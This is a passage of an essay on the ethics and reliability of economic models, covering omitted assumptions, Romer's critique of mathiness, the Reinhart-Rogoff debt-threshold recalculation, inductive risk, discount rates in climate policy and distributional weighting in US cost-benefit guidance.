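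Pfleiderer points out that JP Morgan lost $6.2 billion in 2012 through the bets of one trader, known as the London Whale, and its creditors did not run. So the creditors presumably would not have run if the bank's chief executive had demanded an extra $6.2 billion in bonuses. Something other than the fear of a run stops him from making such a demand. One could object that the board would replace him if he demanded that much, but Pfleiderer answers that a smaller demand would be even less likely to cause a run.

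Such a filter depends on what its user already believes. Pfleiderer accepts this but says that everyone relies on such beliefs. For example, nobody would take seriously a theory that the height of male film stars determines American inflation, however well it fitted the data. Friedman made a similar point about dressmakers' pins, so he used something like this filter too.

In *Chameleon models in economics*, Hatcher and Minford (2023) prefer to test suspicious models rigorously against data wherever possible, rather than reject them in advance. They are right when a good test exists. But Pfleiderer says he asked people who called the discipline of short-term debt "an empirical matter" how they would test it, and most had no answer. A regulator who has to set capital requirements this year can't wait for someone to devise a test.

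The filter can also reject good ideas. Economists once dismissed evidence that cash flow affects investment because it conflicted with what they thought they knew. Diamond's result about one-cent search costs would have looked absurd to anyone who judged it by intuition. So the filter is more useful for deciding which models governments should act on than which ones economists should study.

### Blinders and warning labels

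Saltelli and Giampietro (2015), in *The fallacy of evidence based policy*, make the same distinction about Stiglitz's blinders. They accept blinders used "in the quest for theoretical progress", but object when someone prescribes a policy from a model built with them and conveniently forgets what it leaves out. They cite the anthropologist Steve Rayner, who calls one form of this "displacement", in which an organisation starts to manage a model of its problem instead of the problem.

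For example, a competition authority that used the Dixit–Stiglitz model as evidence that a market is efficient would be forgetting that the model assumes a constant elasticity of demand. Some cases are less clear, because theorists choose titles and write introductions with policy in mind, and officials in a crisis use whatever models they have.

The economist David Colander, who testified to Congress in 2010 about why standard macroeconomic models had failed to anticipate the financial crisis, proposed that models carry warning labels. One for the three-equation model might read, "This model has no banks. Do not use it to judge whether the financial system is safe." Officials would see the label even if they never read the equations. It would have to be specific, because people would soon stop reading a label that said only "all models are simplifications."

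### Mathiness

A warning label also works only if readers can tell what the model's words mean. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth, complained that in some papers they could not. He contrasted mathematical theory, which ties each word tightly to a symbol and each symbol to something measurable, with "mathiness", which looks similar but leaves "ample room for slippage" between words, symbols and measurable things.

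One of Romer's examples is a paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, which adds an input called "location" to production. Location has no unit of measurement, and McGrattan and Prescott state without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a 5-year-old. He also criticises Michele Boldrin and David Levine for a model of "perfectly competitive innovation", in which an inventor is at first the only seller of a new product but has to take its price as given. That assumption is nearly true of one wheat farm among a hundred, which can move the price by only a cent, but it is false of a sole supplier, which can set its own price.

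His most detailed charge concerns a paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll. They derive steady growth from the hard-to-justify assumption that knowledge in effect has no upper limit, even at the start. They then offer an alternative in which knowledge is limited at first but new knowledge arrives very rarely, and say that nobody could tell the two cases apart by observation.

The dispute is about the order in which one takes two limits. In a simplified version, an economy does not grow at all until a discovery arrives, and grows at 2 per cent a year afterwards. If a discovery takes a million years on average, growth will almost certainly be 2 per cent in the very distant future. But an economist who measures growth in any particular century will almost certainly find zero. In symbols, with *g* for growth at date *T* and *β* for the rate at which discoveries arrive,

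lim(*β* → 0) lim(*T* → ∞) *g* = 2 per cent, but lim(*T* → ∞) lim(*β* → 0) *g* = 0.

Romer says that Lucas and Moll used the order that suited them. He seems right that the two cases are observably different, since economists can only observe growth at particular dates.

The macroeconomist David Andolfatto, who was not one of the accused, defended Lucas against another of the charges. Lucas had written in 2009 that adding knowledge embodied in books or machines to a model does not by itself produce lasting growth, and Romer called this an untethered verbal claim. Andolfatto (2015, *in after mathiness of discontent*) replies that Romer's charge is only an opinion about "the use of English, not math". He thinks Romer should have criticised the model's logic and its usefulness for interpreting data. This is a reasonable defence of Lucas's character, since one loose sentence does not show that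 he meant to mislead anybody. But it doesn't answer Romer's complaint that the English and the mathematics did not match. Romer also did criticise the logic of Lucas's paper with Moll.

Romer does not want economists to use less mathematics. In *Mathiness and Academic Identity* he also denies that errors in proofs, or abstract models that turn out to be useless, count as mathiness. He worries that readers cannot easily tell mathiness from real theory, just as buyers of used cars cannot easily spot a bad one. If mathiness wastes their time too often, they will stop reading theory carefully, and theorists will then have little reason to write it carefully. He noticed that colleagues, referees and editors had all missed an error in one of Lucas's proofs, and took this as a sign that it was already happening.

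### Growth above 90 per cent debt

Readers can also miss omissions in a paper with hardly any mathematics. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped annual data since 1946 from 20 rich countries by the size of government debt. Growth averaged 2.8 per cent a year when debt was between 60 and 90 per cent of national income, and −0.1 per cent when debt was above 90 per cent. Politicians in Europe and America cited the 90 per cent threshold when arguing for cuts in public spending.

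Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's averages and could not. They sent him their spreadsheet, and in 2013 he published a recalculation with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. The three found that growth averaged 2.2 per cent when public debt was above 90 per cent of GDP.

Saltelli and Giampietro trace the original result to a coding error. There was one, but it explains little of the difference. The formula for the average left out the first five countries in alphabetical order, of which Belgium mattered most. Reinhart and Rogoff had also made two choices that were not slips. They left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave every country equal weight, however many years it had spent above 90 per cent. The figures that Herndon and his co-authors published for each country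 show what happens when one adds the changes in turn:

| Calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| All available years, each counting equally | 2.2% |
| Each country counting equally instead | 1.9% |
| Also leaving out the early post-war years | 0.3% |
| Also leaving out five countries by mistake | 0.0% |
| Also miscopying one figure for New Zealand | −0.1% |

The two choices account for 1.9 points of the difference, and the two mistakes for 0.4. New Zealand accounts for most of the drop from 1.9 to 0.3. It had five years of high debt, with average growth of 2.6 per cent, but omitting the early years left only 1951, when output fell by 7.6 per cent. That one year then counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged growth of 2.4 per cent.

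Someone who checked the choices one at a time would have missed how much they lower the average together. Equal weighting alone lowers it from 2.2 per cent to 1.9, and so does leaving out the early years alone. Together they lower it to 0.3, because the weighting magnifies the effect of New Zealand's missing years.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error immediately but denied choosing years to get a result. They said they were still assembling their database when they wrote the paper and had not yet checked the early figures for those countries. They defended equal weighting as a standard way to stop a few countries with long spells of high debt from dominating the average. They noted that they had also reported median growth, which was 1.6 per cent, and that even in their critics' figures, growth was a percentage point lower when debt was above 90 per cent of GDP than in the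 next group down. A later paper by Reinhart, Rogoff and Vincent Reinhart, covering two centuries, had found a similar gap.

The defence of the weighting is good, because if each year counts equally, Belgium, Greece and Britain supply 63 of the 110 observations. Either method is acceptable, but readers needed to know that the choice mattered so much, and that one country's average rested on a single year. The reply about the missing years may well be true, but it came three years after the paper.

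Neither calculation shows that debt slows growth, since slow growth also raises debt relative to income. The American average of −2.0 per cent comes from 1946 to 1949 and reflects the end of war production. A reader who checked every cell of the spreadsheet would not learn this, because the spreadsheet contains nothing about the war.

### Official rules

Governments have begun to require some of this disclosure from their own modellers. Impact assessments are the studies that accompany the European Commission's proposals for laws, and the Commission's guidance on them included sensitivity auditing in 2015. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) cites the 2023 guidance for the principle that an audit covers a model's assumptions and the framing of the problem as well as its inputs. An impact assessment must have an annex describing its analytical methods, and the Commission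 keeps a public inventory of the models it uses.

The British rules followed an expensive mistake. In 2012 the government cancelled the award of a contract to run trains between London and Scotland because officials had miscalculated the financial guarantee they demanded from each bidder. They had used a model built for another purpose and treated its inflation-adjusted figures as ordinary cash amounts. The bidders could not see how officials had worked out the guarantee, so they were badly placed to spot the error. The Treasury then reviewed models across government and published the Aqua Book, its guidance on analysis, in 2015.

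The Aqua Book separates the roles of commissioning an analysis, carrying it out and checking it. It requires analysis to be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, open about uncertainty and robust, with more checking where more is at stake. These requirements are sensible, and separating the roles would have given someone the job of asking what the railway model was for. But in 2022 the National Audit Office still found that departments published too little about their most important models and often did too little to analyse uncertainty.

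Even full publication would not make a model easy to judge. Anyone who reads the code of an older DSGE model can see that it has only one household, but not how much that assumption affects how interest rates work in the model.

Publishing an assumption does not justify it either. Nordhaus stated openly which sectors he considered safe from climate change, and critics were still disputing that assumption thirty years later.

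## When is an omission ethically justified?

Readers who know exactly what a modeller left out can still disagree about whether the modeller should have left it out. Suppose that growing each bushel of wheat puts enough fertiliser into the river to cost the people who fish there $1. A price forecast can leave out this cost without wronging anyone.

But an economist who uses the wheat model to decide how much wheat should be grown will recommend 600 thousand bushels. A tax of $1 a bushel would cut sales to 550 thousand. That would spare the fishers $50,000 of harm, while buyers and farms would lose only $25,000 from the lost trade. (The tax only moves money to the government.) So 600 thousand is the best output only if the fishers' losses count for nothing, and an economist who recommends it gives those losses no weight, even if she never thought about them.

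Friedman held that positive economics is in principle independent of ethics, and the forecast fits his description. Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that the ideal of value-free science allows moral and political values to influence which topics scientists choose, but not how they assess whether a claim is true. In 1953, the year of Friedman's essay, a philosopher argued that values belong in that assessment too.

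### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, notes that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". They should demand a very high probability before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but can accept a lower one for the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

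Suppose a ministry has to declare the river safe or unsafe. If it wrongly says "safe", the fishers lose $9 million. If it wrongly says "unsafe", the farms lose $1 million because they have to use less fertiliser. To minimise the expected loss, the ministry should say "safe" only when the probability of safety is above 90 per cent, since 10 per cent of $9 million equals 90 per cent of $1 million. If it left out the fishers' losses, it would say "safe" whatever the evidence.

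The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make long before they accept or reject anything. In one of her cases, research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Counting every doubtful case as a tumour will raise more false alarms, while counting none will miss more real dangers. Douglas did not think that values could replace evidence, since wanting a chemical to be safe gives a scientist no more reason to believe that it is.

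The argument applies to Friedman's phrase "good enough for the purpose in hand". He said that when a better theory takes more resources to use, the gain in accuracy has to justify them. Suppose a cheap model of the river wrongly classifies it as safe in 10 years out of 100, and a detailed one does so in only 2 but costs $200,000 a year more. If each mistake costs $9 million, the detailed model prevents an average of $720,000 in losses a year, well above its extra cost. If each mistake costs $1 million, it prevents only $80,000 a year, and the cheap model is good enough. Choosing between the models therefore requires deciding whose losses to count and how much they matter.

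Friedman could answer that this decision belongs to normative economics. People who disagree about the value of fish can still agree on the fact that the simpler model is wrong in 10 years out of 100. This preserves his claim that predictions can be objective. But then whether a model is "good enough" is partly an ethical judgement, and he had presented it as something economists could find out by checking predictions.

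In the best-known reply to Rudner, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. A vaccine that is 99 per cent certain to be harmless may be acceptable for pets but not for children, and the scientists testing it don't always know who will get it. In the river example, scientists would report a 92 per cent chance of safety, and elected officials would weigh the farms against the fish.

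Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which is the same kind of decision. But people can be 92 per cent confident of something without first settling whether they are exactly 92 per cent confident. Douglas's version of the argument is harder to answer, because the 92 per cent depends on earlier choices, such as how to count the borderline slides. A model with only twenty yes-or-no choices has more than a million versions, so no modeller can report them all. Scientists can report the few choices that change the answer most, which leaves most of the decision, though not all of it, to officials.

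Isaac Levi, another philosopher, argued in 1960 that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and that scientists can follow their own standards when deciding what to believe. For example, if everyone uses the same 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, nobody has to weigh farms against fish when analysing data. A common threshold makes results easier to compare, but it is too lax for some uses and too strict for others. Dressel points out that Rudner's followers make a strong claim, that even a perfect scientist could not be value-free. Critics of economic models need only the weaker claim that modellers with limited time and money have to decide which errors to worry about.

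### What a recession costs

Economists also make value judgements when they combine many people's losses into one number. Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in 2003, asked how much people would gain if governments could eliminate all the ups and downs in consumption. For a single consumer who stands for everyone, his answer is

gain = ½*γσ*²,

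as a share of consumption. Here *σ* measures how far consumption typically strays from its trend, and *γ* is risk aversion, or how much people dislike the uncertainty. American data for 1947 to 2001 give *σ* = 0.032. With *γ* = 1 the gain is ½ × 0.032², or about 0.05 per cent.

Suppose someone who spends $40,000 in a normal year is equally likely to spend 3.2 per cent more ($41,280) or 3.2 per cent less ($38,720). When *γ* is 1, this person would be just as happy with a certain $39,980, so steady consumption is worth an extra $20 a year. Lucas thought that better policy could remove at most 30 per cent of the fluctuations. Even allowing for objections to his calculation, he did not expect gains of more than a tenth of a per cent. He put the gain from ending 10 per cent inflation at 1 per cent of income, and the gain from abolishing taxes on capital income at 2 to 4 per cent of consumption.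 He concluded that governments had far more to gain from better tax policy than from fighting recessions more skilfully.

The calculation treats a recession as a small loss for everybody, but most people keep their jobs and a few lose a great deal. Suppose total consumption falls by 2.5 per cent. Everyone could lose 2.5 per cent, or one person in twenty could lose half their consumption while the others lose nothing. The table shows how much worse the second case is for different values of *γ*, using the standard formula in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power −*γ*.

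| *γ* | Value of an extra dollar to someone with half as much | Concentrated loss compared with shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 times | 1.37 |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.95 |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.89 |

With a *γ* of 3, a 2.5 per cent loss of total consumption does almost three times as much damage when it falls on one person in twenty as when it is spread evenly over everyone. Average consumption is the same in both cases.

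Lucas knew this and devoted a section of his address to it. In a model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, people cannot fully insure themselves against risks such as unemployment. Eliminating business cycles is worth about 0.1 per cent of consumption on average, but 4 per cent to unemployed people with little wealth. The very rich gain as much as 2 per cent, and a large group in the middle loses. Lucas added that the results for poor people depend heavily on how generous unemployment benefits are. In another model he discussed, bad times bring lasting losses to some workers, and the average gain from eliminating cycles is 0.6 per cent when *γ* is 2 and 2.5 per cent when it is 4.

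So he did not conceal the unequal burden, but he still based his conclusion on averages. Both figures come from the same simulation, but the 0.1 per cent is more useful to a government that wants to raise average welfare, and the 4 per cent to one that cares most about its worst-off citizens. A government cannot choose between these aims by collecting more data on consumption.

Economists dispute the average as well. Barlevy (2004), in *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth*, argues that fluctuations also slow growth, which makes them about a hundred times as costly as Lucas first estimated. Reis puts the cost between 0.5 and 5 per cent of consumption. The 0.032 figure also comes from decades when governments were already trying to prevent recessions, so it can show what they might still gain but not what their existing efforts are worth. *The Welfare Costs of Business Cycles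 Unveiled* estimates the two separately.

### A trillion dollars in a hundred years

Averaging hides differences between people alive at the same time. Discounting determines how much people who are not yet born count. Economists who compare a cost today with a benefit later convert the later one into its value today, using an annual percentage called the discount rate. If climate change will do a trillion dollars of harm in a hundred years, the rate largely determines whether preventing it seems worthwhile:

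| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government | $249 billion |
| 2% | Starting rate in US guidance of 2023 | $138 billion |
| 4.3% | Close to the rate in Nordhaus's later models | $15 billion |
| 7% | Higher of two rates in US guidance of 2003 | $1.2 billion |

If preventing the harm cost $100 billion today, a government would pay at either of the first two rates but not at the others.

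The usual formula for the rate is

discount rate = *ηg* + *δ*,

where *g* is the growth of consumption per person. The term *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, like *γ* in Lucas's formula. The last term, *δ*, reduces the weight of people's welfare merely because they live later. With *g* at 1.3 per cent, *η* at 1 and *δ* at 0.1 per cent, the rate is Stern's 1.4 per cent. With 1.9 per cent, 1.45 and 1.5 per cent, it is about 4.3.

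At a *δ* of 1.5 per cent, the welfare of someone living in a hundred years counts 23 per cent as much as that of someone alive now. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, call this "essentially discrimination by date of birth". They accept only a small *δ*, to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. They object less to *ηg*, since a dollar matters less to richer people. But if climate change makes future people poorer than we are, *g* is negative and the discount rate can be too. An economist who fixes the rate before estimating the damage has therefore assumed that the damage will not be catastrophic.

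Nordhaus defended higher discount rates by pointing to what other investments earn. A hundred dollars grows to $402 in a century at 1.4 per cent a year, and to $6,736 at 4.3 per cent. If ordinary investments earn the higher return, people in 2126 would be better off inheriting the proceeds than a slightly cooler planet. This argument holds if somebody invests the money for a hundred years and gives it to the people harmed by the warming. Stern and colleagues reply that governments do not do this, and that market interest rates reflect only how people today weigh their own present against their own future. They add that cutting emissions is a form of insurance, because it pays most when the climate turns out worse than expected. People accept low returns on insurance, so comparing it with the average return on shares or factories is misleading.

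### What climate models leave out

Stern and his co-authors think the argument over discounting has distracted economists from worse problems. They criticise integrated assessment models such as Nordhaus's DICE, which combine a model of the economy with one of the climate. The "optimal" policy in DICE lets the world warm by more than 3°C by 2100, whereas almost every government has agreed to try to keep warming well below 2°C. They argue that the governments are right and that the models' results differ because of what the models omit.

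The most important omission is extreme risk. Suppose people have a *γ* of 3 and face a one in a hundred chance of losing 99 per cent of everything they consume. Their average loss is about 1 per cent, but under the standard formula they would accept a certain loss of 90 per cent to avoid the risk. If the possible loss is 99.9 per cent, they would give up 99 per cent. Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that if catastrophes are bad enough and not too improbable, the calculation has no finite answer. Nordhaus replied that the problem disappears if the risk grows slowly enough and the discount rate is high enough, but Weitzman did not think any plausible rate would remove it.

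The models also usually have one representative person, as Lucas's formula does, although poor people live in more exposed places and have less insurance. Francis Dennig and colleagues let income and damage differ within regions and found that these differences could matter as much as the discount rate. A third omission is market failures other than pollution. For instance, inventors of clean technology cannot capture all the benefits of their work, and a firm with a profitable green project may be unable to borrow. Public help with such problems can make cutting emissions much cheaper than it is in the models.

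Stern and his co-authors propose a "guardrail" approach. Governments first agree on a limit that keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, as they do with alcohol limits for drivers, and then ask economists for the best way to stay within it. People can agree on such a limit even if they disagree about discounting.

Joseph Aldy and colleagues offered a reasonable defence of integrated assessment models in 2021. They think the faults lie in particular versions of the models, not in the method. In 2020, Martin Hänsel and colleagues had updated DICE with newer climate science, larger damages and experts' views on discounting, and its best policy then roughly matched the governments' targets. Stern and colleagues accept these findings but conclude instead that models which give such different answers are of little use to policymakers. In one survey, estimates of the harm from an extra tonne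 of carbon dioxide ranged from −$13 to $2,387.

They are right about the sensitivity, but a guardrail also requires ethical judgments. Somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable and what cost is moderate, and people in a country where many lack electricity may decide differently from people in a rich one. Stern and his co-authors concede that adding a temperature limit to a model does not show where the limit should be.

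The choice of omissions has already affected American law. During Donald Trump's first term, the government put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 at $8, largely because it counted only harm within the United States. It used this figure to justify replacing limits on emissions from power stations with weaker ones. Officials gave people abroad a weight of zero, as the wheat economist did with the fishers, although climate science did not require them to.

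### Whose dollar?

American agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, and they normally add up dollars without asking who gains or loses them. What people will pay for clean air or safer roads depends partly on how wealthy they are, so this method gives more weight to the preferences of the rich, even though it looks neutral.

In November 2023 the Biden administration let agencies use weights instead. Its guidance recommended an elasticity of 1.4, which plays the same role as *η* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). A dollar to a household with half the typical income counts as 2^1.4, or about $2.64, and a dollar to one with twice the typical income counts as 38 cents. Suppose a regulation brings $15 million of benefits to the richer group and costs the poorer group $10 million. Without weights, the net gain is $5 million.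 With them, the benefits come to about $6 million and the costs to $26 million, a net loss of around $20 million.

Agencies could choose whether to use the weights, but they had to publish the unweighted result as well. The same guidance lowered the standard discount rate to 2 per cent and, in some cases, had agencies count effects on people abroad. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the companion guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version.

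Weights face a serious objection. With an elasticity of 1.4, a regulation that takes a dollar from the richer household and gives only 15 cents to the poorer one still counts as an improvement. The government could help the poorer household far more cheaply by taxing the richer one and sending it the money, so many economists would leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Supporters of weights answer that governments often don't send the money. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends weights as a way to overcome bias against people with lower incomes.

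The dispute continues. In November 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) drew attention to an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that tax and benefit rules should not have to pass a cost-benefit test. The unweighted test suits such rules badly because a dollar that moves from one household to another adds nothing to the total, so the test leaves out the main purpose of benefit payments.

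### Four criteria

Saltelli asked for ethical criteria as well as technical ones, and the literature suggests four. The least controversial is that modellers should state their normative premises. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make and those they might have made instead. In slides for a talk at Princeton, Stern (2022) says the values and discounting behind policy decisions "require explicit analysis and discussion". But stating a premise is not enough to justify it, since an official who openly gives no weight to foreigners may still be wrong to do so.

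Modellers can also report results under rival values, as the 2023 guidance required of any agency that used weights. If a regulation passes with and without weights, people with different views about inequality needn't argue about it. If it passes only without them, officials know that their decision depends on their view of inequality. This is the most useful of the four criteria because it shows which value judgements change the answer. It works only for values that someone has thought to include and for people who are already in the model.

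Another criterion is that an omission should not favour whoever commissioned the model. For this reason, Saltelli wants auditors to look at the interests and power relationships behind a model. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) describes a recent case in which the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that scrapping the standards would bring net benefits. An analysis that corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors found a net loss of $670 billion.

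A strict rule against omissions that help a model's sponsor would condemn too much. A ministry that wants cheap bread may leave a river out of its model simply because nobody has measured the fertiliser reaching it. A fairer test is whether the sponsor would have accepted the same omission if it had pushed the result the other way. An omission that helps the sponsor is a reason to check how much it matters, whether the sponsor is a government or a campaign group.

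The fourth criterion is that the people affected should be heard. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* contrasts two ways to organise this. Under the "demarcation model", scientists supply the facts, politicians make the decisions, and separate institutions keep them from interfering with each other. Under "extended participation", stakeholders deliberate with the experts, as in the extended peer community of sensitivity auditing. The paper favours the second, arguing that nobody can fully separate facts from values.

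Participation can improve a model as well as make it fairer. From 2007, residents of Pickering, a Yorkshire town that floods, worked with university scientists on a model of the local river. Official plans had concentrated on a wall through the town, which was too expensive. The group modelled small dams upstream instead, and the government later paid for a similar scheme. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, the US executive order behind the 2023 guidance also provided for wider public participation in rule-making before Trump revoked it.

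But the people who come to meetings may not represent those affected. A tax of $1 a bushel would cost each of the hundred wheat farms nearly $2,900 a year. If 5,000 people fish in the river, each would gain $10. The farmers will come to every meeting and may hire an economist, while most of the fishers will stay at home. The people who attend are also unelected, whereas voters can remove a minister.

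People may also bargain over facts. If the farmers say that a bushel of wheat does no harm to the river and the fishers say it does $2 of harm, they may settle on $1, which everyone can accept but no evidence supports. Anne Glover, a former chief scientific adviser to the president of the European Commission, wanted evidence-gathering kept further from politics because she had seen officials look for evidence to fit policies they had already chosen. Letting interested parties help build the models could make this worse.

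These objections are strongest against letting stakeholders set a model's numbers, and much weaker against letting stakeholders say what the model should include, which results it should report and which values it should compare. The fishers may also know when the fish began to die, and economists can check their account like any other evidence.

Even a well-run meeting leaves some people out. The fishers can attend a meeting about the river, but most people affected by the climate of 2126 are not yet born, and the model accounts for their interests only through assumptions such as *δ*.
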